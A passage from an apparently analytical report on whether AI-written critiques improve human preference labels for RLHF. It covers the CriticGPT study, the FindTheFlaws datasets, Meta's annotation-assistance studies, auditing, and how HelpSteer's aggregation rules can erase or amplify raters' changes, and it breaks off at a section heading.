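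Raters can also change their judgments once they learn how common flaws are. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of answers with expert notes on their errors, provides a small piece of evidence. Two clinicians reviewed each of 319 medical answers by GPT-4. One clinician reviewed all of them, and a pool of doctors supplied the second opinions. Before the last 170 answers, the researchers told the reviewers that the model got only about 20% of such questions right. The first clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while the pool's stayed at 54%. The questions also changed, so this is only suggestive. But participants in a planted-flaw study may realize that most answers contain a flaw, and so believe critiques more readily than raters who see mostly good answers.

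The combined effect could raise or lower accuracy. Suppose natural flaws are diffuse, so that *h* falls from 0.50 to 0.30 while *d* stays at 0.10. With *e* at 0.10, the critiques now lower accuracy by 6 points. If the critic also doesn't criticize most good answers and *d* falls to 0.02, the critiques raise accuracy by about 1 point.

### The CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues' 2024 study is the published work closest to a production pipeline. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to quote parts of an answer and comment on what was wrong with them. Almost all the questions and answers came from OpenAI's own RLHF pipeline, filtered to keep answers that were at least half Python code.

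The contractors were also realistic, since they came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. More experienced contractors rechecked a random share of the critique comparisons, 14% for the median contractor. The pace was much less realistic. Contractors writing their own critiques could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes each, while some of the Bard raters described earlier had three minutes.

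To plant a bug, a contractor edited a model-written answer and then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractor also ran a critic on the edited code three times and was supposed to make the bug trickier if the critic caught it every time. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the code with their own description of the bug, rating each on a seven-point scale for whether it caught the bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems.

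The evaluation used two sets of known bugs. Contractors had planted the bugs in the first set. The second set consisted of natural bugs that an earlier rater had noticed, described and marked down, which the researchers call "human-detected" bugs.

Natural bugs that somebody has already caught are a biased sample of natural bugs. Suppose half of all bugs are easy, with an 80% chance that a rater catches them, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. Then 80% of the caught bugs are easy and 80% of the missed ones are hard. A critique can only correct a label that the rater got wrong, and most of those labels will involve hard bugs. McAleese and colleagues partly confirm this, reporting that the detected bugs were easier for people to find than the planted ones. The study's main comparisons therefore cover hard bugs that a person planted and natural bugs that a person had already found, but not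 the natural bugs that people miss.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to human-written ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than humans did. Its advantage was much smaller on detected bugs.

| Comparison on detected bugs | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
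| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The 69% intervals are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. Every result stays above 50% even when the intervals are doubled, so the preferences hold at roughly the 95% level too. The drop from over 80% to about 63% is one of the few published measurements of how a critique result changes when natural flaws replace planted ones. Naturalness doesn't explain the whole drop, because people write better critiques when the bugs are easier, which also narrows the gap between their critiques and the ones they are compared with.

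None of these percentages is a help rate, because contractors were judging critiques and nobody revised a preference label.

#### Invented problems

CriticGPT's critiques contained many more nitpicks and invented problems than human ones, though fewer than ChatGPT's. When people started from a CriticGPT critique, their critiques had fewer of these than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone. They often deleted comments they disagreed with, and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone but no more so than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mostly by filtering.

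McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. A search procedure generated up to 28 critiques of an answer and selected one using a quality score plus a bonus for each passage the critique highlighted. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that included more real bugs but also more false ones. They did not know which setting would produce the best training data, and considered it too expensive to run a separate round of RLHF data collection for each.

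The formula for accuracy suggests that which critic setting is better depends on *e*. Suppose a talkative setting gives *h* = 0.50 and *d* = 0.10, while a cautious one gives 0.35 and 0.03. If 40% of first labels are wrong, the talkative setting raises accuracy by 14 points and the cautious one by 12. If 10% are wrong, the talkative setting lowers accuracy by 4 points, while the cautious one raises it by almost 1. A team that tunes its critic on a test set full of planted bugs would pick the talkative setting, which could make its production labels worse.

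Planting bugs also affected what the critic learned. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs, and on detected bugs it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT. But critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both sets in automated evaluations, perhaps because contractors agreed less about which critiques were good. Planted bugs therefore seem useful for training a critic, but it seems risky to test it only on them.

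#### The null result on competition code

One of the study's smaller experiments is in some ways the most relevant, because it measured whether critiques helped people choose the right answer. McAleese and colleagues had a model attempt difficult programming-competition problems repeatedly, until they had one solution to each that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors from the same pool then had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. Some saw a model-written critique of each solution.

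The critiques made no significant difference in this experiment. Unlike the main comparisons, it used natural flaws that nobody had caught beforehand, and its tests supplied an independent answer.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this result. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and it wrote only one critique per solution. It couldn't spot the bugs in the failed solutions, and the researchers suspect a mismatch in computing effort, since they had sampled the answering model many times to get any correct solutions. Models have become much better at programming since then, and a current critic would probably do better. The experiment also had no first labels, so it couldn't have measured *h* or *d* even if the critiques had worked. Still, this experiment and Saunders and colleagues' abandoned test on comparisons are two null or inconclusive results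 from OpenAI on the task closest to preference labeling.

### The answers that raters called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for flaws that raters had missed in real training data. They took a large set of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them not about code, and used CriticGPT to critique each one. If the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

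The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT alleged a problem, whereas the 6% comes from flawless-rated answers that were not filtered this way. If CriticGPT has any skill at finding problems, the first group contained more bad answers to begin with, so the fourfold difference does not show that critiques quadruple the number of errors people catch.

That difference alone could produce the entire gap. Suppose CriticGPT alleges a problem in 20% of flawless-rated answers, and that second raters who see no critique would mark down 24% of those and 1.5% of the rest. The overall rate without critiques would be

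$$0.20 \times 0.24 + 0.80 \times 0.015 = 0.06$$

which matches the published figure. In this scenario CriticGPT is very good at picking out answers for a second opinion, and reading its critiques changes nobody's mind.

At the other extreme, CriticGPT might flag problems more or less at random. Second raters without critiques would then mark down about 6% of the answers it flagged, and the critiques would account for the other 18 points. Some of those 18 points would come from raters correcting errors that had been overlooked, and some from raters being persuaded by wrong critiques. The study can't separate the two because no independent expert checked the answers. The reviewers' task made persuasion somewhat more likely, because they were judging a specific alleged problem.

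Two more comparisons would settle most of this. The first would randomly assign which reviewers of flagged answers see the critique, which removes the difference in selection. In the second, experts would judge a sample of the answers without knowing what the critic alleged, which would show whether the critiques corrected reviewers or only persuaded them.

The result is encouraging for using critiques to choose which answers to review again, and McAleese and colleagues found that prioritizing answers by the score of their critiques raised the chance of finding a problem. But in 76% of cases the reviewer did not think the critique had found anything that substantially lowered the rating. A critic that is wrong or trivial that often on good-looking answers gives raters many chances to change a correct label to a wrong one.

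The 6% figure suggests that few labels of this kind are obviously wrong, though two raters can easily miss the same flaw, and calling one answer flawless is a different judgment from choosing the better of two. If *e* in a pipeline were near 6%, a critic with a help rate of 50% would need a harm rate of about 3% or less to be worth using on every item.

### What OpenAI reported afterwards

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*, the June 2024 post that accompanied the study, announced that the company was beginning to integrate critics like CriticGPT into its labeling pipeline. It also acknowledged that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing problems the critic invented, but it did not report how often this happens.

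OpenAI does not appear to have published results from that integration. Its later statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, mentions AI-written critiques only as something the company demonstrated in the past.

The most informative follow-up, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), concerns a different use, an automated reviewer that comments on proposed changes to software. The post says that CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The quoted remark probably refers to code review, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI ever used a critic in preference labeling.

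The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, which raises the share of real problems it finds and cuts false alarms. Its designers chose to let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want it to comment only if the expected benefit of a correct comment exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a wrong one. This is the same trade-off as between *h* and *d*, with the rater's time added as a third term.

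Inside OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is evidence from natural flaws in real work, which most critique research lacks. But programmers may act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct one. They also have to live with the consequences of their code, which gives them much more reason to investigate a comment than a rater who has been shown two strangers' answers.

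Critiques of natural work can be hard to check. In the talk version of *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a review comment was correct when the code was not their own. Several times she dismissed a comment on her own older code and realized only after an hour of digging that it was right. A rater with ten minutes would have rejected those comments and counted them as invented problems.

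### Finding natural flaws that nobody has caught

The direct method is to draw items at random from the pipeline, including those that raters were happy with, and have experts examine them thoroughly. If 5% of items contain an uncaught flaw, a team needs to examine about 400 items to find 20 flawed ones. If two experts each spend half an hour on every item, that takes 400 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for the flaw rate still runs from about 3% to 8%. Planting flaws in 400 items takes much less work.

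A critic can reduce the work by showing experts where to look, provided that they also examine some items it did not flag. Suppose it flags 200 of 1,000 items. Experts examine 100 of the flagged items and find 24 flaws, then examine 100 of the other 800 and find two. This implies about 48 flaws among the flagged items and 16 among the rest, for an overall rate of about 6.4%. The estimate for the unflagged items is imprecise because it rests on two flaws, but without it the team would measure only the flaws its own critic detects.

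The experts should make their first judgment before they see any allegation, or they may be persuaded in the same way as the raters. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic errors in model answers, has a reasonable procedure. Two native speakers first mark errors independently, and language models then suggest more. An error marked by one speaker needs the other's approval, and an error suggested by a model needs approval from both. This adds errors that the speakers missed at first, but it leaves out real errors on which they disagree, so the final count is conservative.

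A yes-or-no verdict on each alleged error loses useful information. In *Counsel* (2026), experts judging alleged errors in the work of AI agents could mark each one as "spot on", in the right place but poorly reasoned, or something that should not have been flagged. The middle category matters for critique experiments because a critique that correctly says the lease answer is wrong, but cites the wrong clause, may lead a rater to the right label but also teach them to trust bad reasoning.

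The overlap between two independent reviewers' findings can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 30 flaws, the other finds 24, and 18 are common to both. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the flaws, those 24 imply a total of about 40. Together the two found 36 different flaws, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Here the estimate is usually too low, because subtle flaws tend to escape both reviewers.

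Natural flaws can sometimes be identified later, when tests expose faulty code, as in the competition experiment, or published corrections expose faulty research. Ebadian and colleagues mention SPOT, a benchmark that draws on papers with errata or retractions. The errors in these papers are natural and got past at least one round of review, but they are still a selected group, because somebody eventually noticed them and thought them worth correcting.

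Ordinary quality checks are no substitute for any of this. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes rechecking 100 annotations about research papers with help from GPT-4.1 mini. The annotations had already passed human quality assurance, but the recheck found 26% of them wrong. The annotators mostly recorded facts about how each paper produced its data, which is much more clear-cut than deciding which of two answers is better.

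### What FindTheFlaws offers

A team that wants to test raters before collecting its own flaws can start with the five datasets in FindTheFlaws. Experts have checked the answers and usually described what is wrong with the flawed ones. Only two of the datasets contain mainly natural flaws.

| Dataset | Contents | Origin of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions with GPT-4's answers | Natural, but chosen so that about 80% of the answers are wrong |
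| CELS | 452 model-written arguments on law, surgery and Lojban | Natural errors, though half the arguments defend an assigned wrong answer |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions | Planted by a model, then usually revised by experts to fool non-experts |
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 mathematics and science questions | Planted by a model, then reviewed by the researchers |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems, half with buggy solutions | Planted by a model, which then failed to find them |

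Adversarial MedQA shows that natural flaws can be far more common in a dataset than in ordinary use. GPT-4 made the medical errors unprompted, but the researchers selected questions it tended to get wrong, so an accuracy gain measured on the whole set would be a poor guide to the gain in ordinary use. A team can still use the set to estimate *h* and *d* separately and then apply the *e* from its own pipeline, though hard questions may give different rates from typical ones.

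Python650 also contains some natural flaws, in GPT-4's explanations of the code. Even when an explanation correctly judged whether the code worked, annotators found problems with it in 323 of 648 cases. These explanations resemble critiques that are right for the wrong reason, and a team could use them to test whether raters check the reasoning or just accept the verdict.

The expert results also show how difficult natural flaws can be to recognize. On the reliable part of Adversarial MedQA, a single clinician accepted 92% of the correct answers but recognized only 44% of the flawed ones. The clinician's account of an error matched the reference account 34% of the time. On Python650, where the bugs were planted, experts correctly judged 98% of solutions. Medicine and programming differ in many ways, so planting doesn't explain all of that gap, but anyone who has tested raters only on planted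 bugs could badly overestimate how well they will judge medical answers.

Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. Both clinicians may have been wrong, the answer key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ. Excluding these questions makes sense when the aim is a trustworthy answer key, but it also removes some of the hardest cases, which a production pipeline would still label.

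The models that wrote the answers in FindTheFlaws date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models make different mistakes. FindTheFlaws is therefore better suited to piloting the experiment than to producing the final results for a critic that will review current models' answers.

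## Fitting a critique step into a vendor's workflow

A laboratory experiment ends with the rater's final label. In a vendor's project, an auditor may send that label back, a formula combines it with other raters' labels, and a filter may remove the pair before training starts. So a critique can improve a rater's judgment without changing the training data, or sway one or two raters and cause the filter to remove the pair.

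Nobody appears to have published a study that follows critiques of preference comparisons through all of these stages. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of annotation, so applying it to critiques requires some inference.

### The contract and the instructions

Lambert describes a seller's market in which vendors favor big customers and famous names, and book scarce specialists, such as mathematicians and programmers, weeks ahead. If a developer adds a critique step after signing, every task takes longer and the schedule is hard to change, so the step belongs in the original contract.

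The contract also has to specify which labels the vendor hands over. *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) studied four annotation companies whose clients normally receive labels only after the companies' quality staff have edited them. A developer in that position never sees the rater's first label and can't calculate *h* or *d*. It needs the first label, the critique the rater saw, the final label and any later change by an auditor, with a timestamp and an anonymous rater ID for each.

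Project rules on AI tools, like the ban on language models for HelpSteer3-Preference, may need an exception for the critique step. The staffing company Mercor makes its contractors install tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, the company has caught some of them doing it. Some raters who are supposed to work without critiques are therefore probably reading them anyway, which reduces the measured benefit of critiques. If critiques add 14 points of accuracy and a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses equally good ones, that group gains an average of 2.8 points and the measured effect falls to 11.2.

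A critique step also makes labeling more expensive. If three raters label each of 10,000 pairs and a critique adds two minutes per label, the extra reading takes 1,000 hours. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* gives average pay of $31 an hour for AI trainers in general and $111 for Mercor's experts. At those rates, the extra reading costs $31,000 (6% of a $500,000 contract) or $111,000 (22%) before the vendor's margin. On platforms that pay per task, the extra reading is unpaid unless the price per task goes up, and a rater who checks a critique properly earns less per hour than one who ignores it. Arends (2026) notes in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that Outlier pays per task.

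The written instructions should tell raters when a confirmed flaw is a reason to change their preference. The critic needs the same instructions, or it will miss flaws that matter to the client and flag others that don't. For example, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA told raters for HelpSteer3-Preference to penalize answers in the wrong language and to consider whether code had enough comments.

A result from one vendor may not hold at another. In the same dataset, Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect the raters were trained differently, though Translated's may also have had easier prompts. A large developer may use raters from many vendors. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

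### Calibration

The vendor delivers in weekly batches. In Lambert's six-week example, the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes the data is visibly improving the model by week four or five.

Raters are still learning the instructions during the early weeks. Suppose their accuracy on gold items would rise from 70% in week one to 78% in week three without critiques. A team that introduced critiques in week two and compared weeks one and three would wrongly credit the critiques with those 8 points.

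Calibration is a good time to test the critic because the team already expects to throw away much of the calibration data. Experts can check a sample of critiques for false alarms before any critiques affect labels the team will keep. One test may not be enough for the whole contract. Developers prefer to collect comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a closely related one, and Lambert notes that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A critic that works well in week one may be reviewing answers from a different model by week six.

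The amount of calibration raters get varies widely. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, put more than 600 applicants for a video-captioning project through six exams and selected the top 3%. The recruits then completed a month of paid training, and those who went on to write captions first studied expert critiques of 100 reference captions. At the other end, the contractor who told Bianet about shrinking time limits also saw the project's workforce triple quickly. In a project like that, help and harm rates from a carefully trained first cohort would be a poor guide to the rates among newcomers.

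### AI help during ordinary batches

After calibration, raters do most of the labeling in ordinary batches, where a critique would normally appear. The best production evidence on AI help at this stage is in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), which reports three studies on Meta's internal labeling platform. Two tested help for annotators while they worked, and the third tested an automated auditor. None involved preference comparisons or recorded a first label, so they give no values of *h* or *d*.

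#### Pre-filled labels

Experienced annotators from outside vendors read comments on social media posts and answered what were in effect eight yes-or-no questions about each comment, such as whether it was relevant or funny. A fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters had already answered the same questions. The researchers randomly split 46 annotators into two equal groups and gave both the same jobs, but showed the model's answers to only one. For that group, the interface displayed the model's confidence scores and pre-selected any label that scored at least 0.5. Auditors' earlier labels served as the answer key.

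Over 1,187 jobs, the pre-filled labels saved an average of 3.17 seconds a job, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 5.71 seconds. Accuracy was 96.5% with the labels and 96.3% without them. With about 9,500 answers in each group, the assisted group made roughly 19 fewer mistakes.

High accuracy can hide errors on rare categories. Few comments counted as "informative or insightful", so annotators could be right about almost all of them by answering no. Of the comments they marked as informative, 62.5% matched the auditors' labels when they worked without assistance, but only 40% did when they had it.

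The unassisted error rate was only 3.7%. At that rate, a critique with a help rate of 50% would break even at a harm rate of just under 2%. On relevance, the question annotators most often got wrong, the error rate was 10.6%, so the break-even harm rate would be about 6% at the same help rate.

Wang and colleagues at Meta set out to measure over-reliance, but they do not report how often annotators kept a wrong pre-selected label, which would show it. They report that annotators took longer when they disagreed with the model, and take this as a sign that professionals examine suggestions critically. That may be right, but difficult comments take longer to label anyway, and the model presumably gets more of them wrong, so the same pattern could appear without extra scrutiny.

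#### Drafted answers

In their other test of live assistance, the researchers had annotators write answers to questions about 714 images. One group of ten could generate a draft with a Llama 3 model, and another group of ten worked alone. The instructions were to treat the draft as a starting point and not to copy it. Auditors compared the two groups' answers without knowing which group had written which. One criterion was "honesty", which in Meta's rubric means factual accuracy.

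| Type of question | Assisted answer more honest | Unassisted answer more honest | Change in time with assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17.4% | 13.6% | +14% |
| Creative expression | 5.0% | 0% | −31% |
| Reading text in the image | 31.1% | 13.3% | +85% |
| Recognizing objects | 6.5% | 30.4% | +108% |
| Understanding the scene | 13.3% | 46.7% | +126% |
| Suggestions | 6.8% | 13.6% | +83% |
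| All questions | 15.9% | 15.6% | +23% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Assisted answers were also 39% longer and slightly more helpful overall, winning 26% of comparisons and losing 23%.

The overall honesty result looks harmless only because 69% of the questions were about knowledge, where drafts helped a little. If the six question types had been equally common, assisted answers would have lost by about 6 points. On objects and scenes, annotators picked up details the model had invented, despite being told not to copy. These annotators were professionals working on a production platform, so over-reliance is not limited to laboratory volunteers.

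They also took more than twice as long on those questions. A team that logs the time raters spend on critiques therefore can't assume that slow raters are checking them. Some of that time went into reading drafts of three to five paragraphs. Each of the smaller categories had fewer than 50 questions, the annotators had never used the tool before, and current models make far fewer mistakes about images, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen today.

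### Audits and returned work

Meta's auditors have special training and usually earn more than other annotators. An auditor grades a piece of work on several criteria, and the platform combines the grades into a score:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \frac{g_i}{G_i}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, *g* the grade and *G* the highest possible grade. In Wang and colleagues' example, an answer gets 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, 2 for truthfulness and 5 for harmlessness, with weights of 30%, 30% and 40%. The score is 0.18 + 0.12 + 0.40, or 70%. If the researchers set the threshold above 70%, the platform marks the work "REDO", returns it to the annotator with the feedback and keeps it out of the training data until it passes.

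When an auditor returns work to a rater, the process has the same structure as a critique experiment, with a first label, an objection and a final label. But the objection comes from someone with power over the rater. We can only infer that auditors' objections change labels more often than ordinary critiques do, because nobody seems to have measured help and harm rates for returned preference labels. For example, McAleese and colleagues had senior contractors recheck some critique comparisons but did not report how the original contractors responded.

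Annotators' pay can depend on what reviewers find. Cen and colleagues paid annotators a bonus when reviewers found no errors in their work, and paid reviewers for valid corrections. Annotators could see each correction and appeal to the project's managers. In the survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. A rater who is worried about money and has no right of appeal may well give in to an auditor who is wrong.

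Pressure of this kind would raise both rates. If it raised *h* from 0.50 to 0.90 and *d* from 0.10 to 0.50, the break-even error rate would rise from 17% to 36%. The auditor would correct nearly every wrong label it objected to, but the audit would still lower overall accuracy wherever raters were initially right more than 64% of the time.

#### How often the reviewer is wrong

*Do we still need Human Annotators?* (2025) provides rare data on how often a reviewer's changes survive when the annotator can contest them. One PhD student labeled the sentiment of sentences from airline reviews, and another checked the labels and proposed 115 changes. The first student accepted 79 of them. The two discussed the other 36 and kept the original label in 25 cases, adopted the reviewer's in nine and agreed on a new one in two. They therefore rejected the reviewer's label in 27 of 115 cases, or 23%. A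 reviewer with authority to overwrite labels would have put all 27 into the dataset, and without an appeals step, a vendor would have no way to notice such cases. The study had no answer key to show which labels were correct, and its results may not carry over to a rater and an auditor, who lack the two students' equal standing.

Audits can also achieve very little. Rädsch and colleagues placed their experiment inside a software company's stream of annotation projects so that the four annotation companies would treat it as ordinary work. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in video frames, and quality staff then edited the outlines directly. With detailed instructions, this editing left the typical overlap with the correct outline unchanged at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained. Giving annotators better instructions helped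 far more and costs relatively little. A developer choosing between adding a critique step and rewriting its guidelines should probably try rewriting the guidelines first.

Cen and colleagues got a much better result from reviewing critiques. They trained one model on unreviewed critiques and another on reviewed ones, then tested how often each model scored the corrected caption above the draft. Review raised the figure from 73.1% to 89.8%. Their reviewers were former top annotators with a financial stake in valid corrections, which may partly explain why their result was better. The test captions presumably went through the same review, which would favor the model trained on reviewed critiques.

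#### Rereading that already happens

Some workflows already have something close to a second-look control. In the safety-labeling project *Aegis2.0* (2025), project leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items and sent annotators corrections with short explanations. Annotators also had at least one full working day between batches to review their own labels. Unlike the corrections, this review day gave annotators time to reconsider without presenting an objection.

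Rereading may improve labels considerably. When annotators revised their own labels in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), agreement rose on all three tasks and accuracy improved. A vendor that already schedules a day for rereading gets part of the gain that a laboratory would attribute to critiques, so a critique step would add only the rest.

Annotators can also redo work without knowing which labels were disputed. In *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?* (2024), which describes a personality detection dataset, checkers told annotators about the general problems in their work, then mixed the faulty items with ordinary ones and had annotators label them all again. A vendor could send some disputed comparisons back this way and others with the objection attached. The difference between the two groups would show how much the objection itself changes labels.

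#### Auditing labels that a critique has changed

Auditors, like the experts who look for uncaught flaws, should judge the comparison before they read the critique. They need to read it afterwards, or they may reverse a good correction without knowing the reason for it.

Whether it works to audit only the labels that raters changed depends on *e*. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons with *h* = 0.50 and *d* = 0.10, if 40% of first labels are wrong, raters change 260 labels, 60 of them wrongly, and leave 740 alone, 200 of which are wrong. The error rate is 23% among changed labels and 27% among unchanged ones, so the audit would skip the group with the higher error rate. If only 10% of first labels are wrong, raters change 140 labels, 90 of them wrongly, and leave 860 alone, 50 of which are wrong. Auditing the changed labels then covers 14% of the labels and nearly two-thirds of the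 errors.

#### An AI judge that returns work

Meta's other study tested whether a model could take over the auditor's job. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 70B grade 397 annotator-written answers on comprehensiveness, grammar and presentation, instruction-following, and tone. Seventeen researchers reviewed the grades and accepted all four for 79.55% of the answers. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 83% for comprehensiveness to 92% for both grammar and instruction-following.

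These figures make the judge look somewhat better than it is. The researchers saw its grades before giving their own, and most grades were "Good", so a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with them much of the time. None of the four criteria covered factual accuracy. The researchers were also told to concentrate on the grades rather than the explanations, though a rater whose work is returned would read the explanation. Nobody measured whether answers improved after being returned.

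In the team's earlier experience, refining the rubric's definitions of criteria and errors had raised the judge's precision by 11% and its recall by 6%. Many researchers found the judge too harsh, although they gave slightly more low grades than it did. If a judge like this reviewed preference labels, raters couldn't simply ignore its objections, so its harm rate needs to be measured before it is allowed to return any labels.

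### How aggregation can erase an update

NVIDIA's datasets are the clearest public example of what happens next. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the company used about 1,000 US annotators through Scale AI. Up to five people rated each answer, and every annotation went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. Scale AI removed annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

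*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later released direct comparisons of the same answers. Three to five annotators per pair rated each answer separately on five-point scales, then compared the two. The team averaged the three most similar comparison scores and dropped the pair if those scores lay more than two points apart. This removed about 10% of pairs. The team also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose scores averaged out to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reused the comparison scale and the rules for combining scores, and added specialist raters, with degrees for science questions and work experience for code.

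Suppose all five raters give a pair +1, and all five are wrong. Two of them read a critique, accept it and change their scores to −2. The rule keeps the three most similar scores, which are the three wrong ones, so the label stays at +1. If a third rater also switches, the rule keeps the three scores of −2 and the label changes to −2.

With five raters who start out unanimous, then, a label flips only if at least three of them switch. When each one switches independently with probability *h*, the chance of that is

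$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}h^k(1-h)^{5-k}$$

A help rate of 50% per rater stays at 50% per pair, but a rate of 35%, like the one in Carro and colleagues' debates, falls to 24%. The same rule protects right labels much more strongly, reducing a harm rate of 10% per rater to 0.9% per pair.

The protection from a majority vote of five raters depends on their making mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all read the same critique. Suppose the 10% harm rate arises because one in five correct labels gets a false critique that persuades half of its readers. Three or more of the five raters then switch on half of those pairs, so the majority vote flips 10% of correct labels, as many as a single rater would.

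With only three raters, there are no spare scores to discard. If one or two raters move from +1 to −2, the spread is three points and the pair is dropped. The table shows the results for 1,000 pairs, 400 of them with wrong first labels, assuming that *h* = 0.50, *d* = 0.10, and raters are initially unanimous on every pair.

| Raters per pair | False critiques | Pairs kept | Share of kept labels that are right |
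|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Mislead raters independently | 1,000 | 79.5% |
| Five | Concentrated on a fifth of right labels | 1,000 | 74.0% |
| Three | Mislead raters independently | 538 | 90.6% |
| Three | Concentrated on a fifth of right labels | 610 | 89.3% |

Accuracy starts at 60% in every row. The three-rater version looks best by a wide margin, but it discards about 40% to 46% of the pairs, the ones on which the critique divided raters. A reward model probably needs those harder comparisons most. Real raters also seldom start out unanimous. On a pair that begins with three wrong scores of +1 and two right ones of −1, a single correction flips the label.

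Showing raters different critiques, or showing some raters none, should make their errors less alike. But if the vendor still removes raters who disagree with their colleagues, a rater who correctly acts on critiques that others never saw will look unreliable. The developer should ask the vendor to compare raters only with others working under the same conditions.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with the preference between them. A critique that appears after the ratings but before the comparison could change the preference without changing the ratings, so the team has to decide in advance whether raters may revise them.

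When an annotator marks both answers as invalid, HelpSteer2-Preference excludes only that annotator's score, while HelpSteer3-Preference excludes the whole pair. With the second rule, a critique that convinces one rater that both answers are invalid also discards the other raters' judgments.

None of this shows up in agreement statistics. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after they removed outlying scores and widely split pairs, and 0.878 after they also removed ties. The filters produced the increase without any rater changing a label. A team that wants to know whether critiques made raters agree more should therefore calculate agreement before filtering, and use gold items to check whether the raters agreed on the right answer.

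A team that has no expert labels for its gold items and uses a panel's majority vote instead may need a larger panel than it uses in production. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes research on evaluation benchmarks in which the usual three to five raters per item were too few for reliable results. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* puts the minimum at ten. The best number depends on what the team is measuring, and a large panel can still share a mistake.

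### Delivery

A developer that receives both first and final labels has to keep them apart. Otherwise its software may treat them as votes from different raters, and a person who corrected +1 to −2 will look like two raters who disagree. Five raters would produce ten scores, and the three most similar could easily be first labels that the raters had withdrawn.

Even correct labels may go unused. Lambert writes that data which doesn't fit smoothly into a training pipeline often goes stale, and that developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. Some ratings have a purpose other than training. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes Google as saying that its raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms but are used in aggregate to help measure how well its systems work. Before claiming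 that critiques improved a reward model's training data, a team should confirm that the labels were included in that data.

Human labels may be only a fraction of that data, because developers also use models to produce preference labels. If people supplied 30% of the labels and a critique step made those labels 4 percentage points more accurate, the accuracy of the whole set would rise by 1.2 points. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, so outsiders can't do this calculation for any current commercial model.

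## Choosing what raters see, and rechecking as they gain experience

A developer can show raters all or only some parts of a critic's output. For the lease question, the critic could give only the verdict that answer A is wrong, or add a confidence score of 85%. It could explain that the lease requires sixty days' notice and answer A gives thirty. It could quote the notice clause and leave the rater to draw the conclusion, or it could present two arguments, one for each answer. Raters can see any of these before they choose an answer or only afterwards.

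Most critiques include both a verdict and reasoning, because critics naturally write that way. Evidence suggests that showing raters both helps most when the critic is right and does the most harm when it is wrong.

### Before or after the first label

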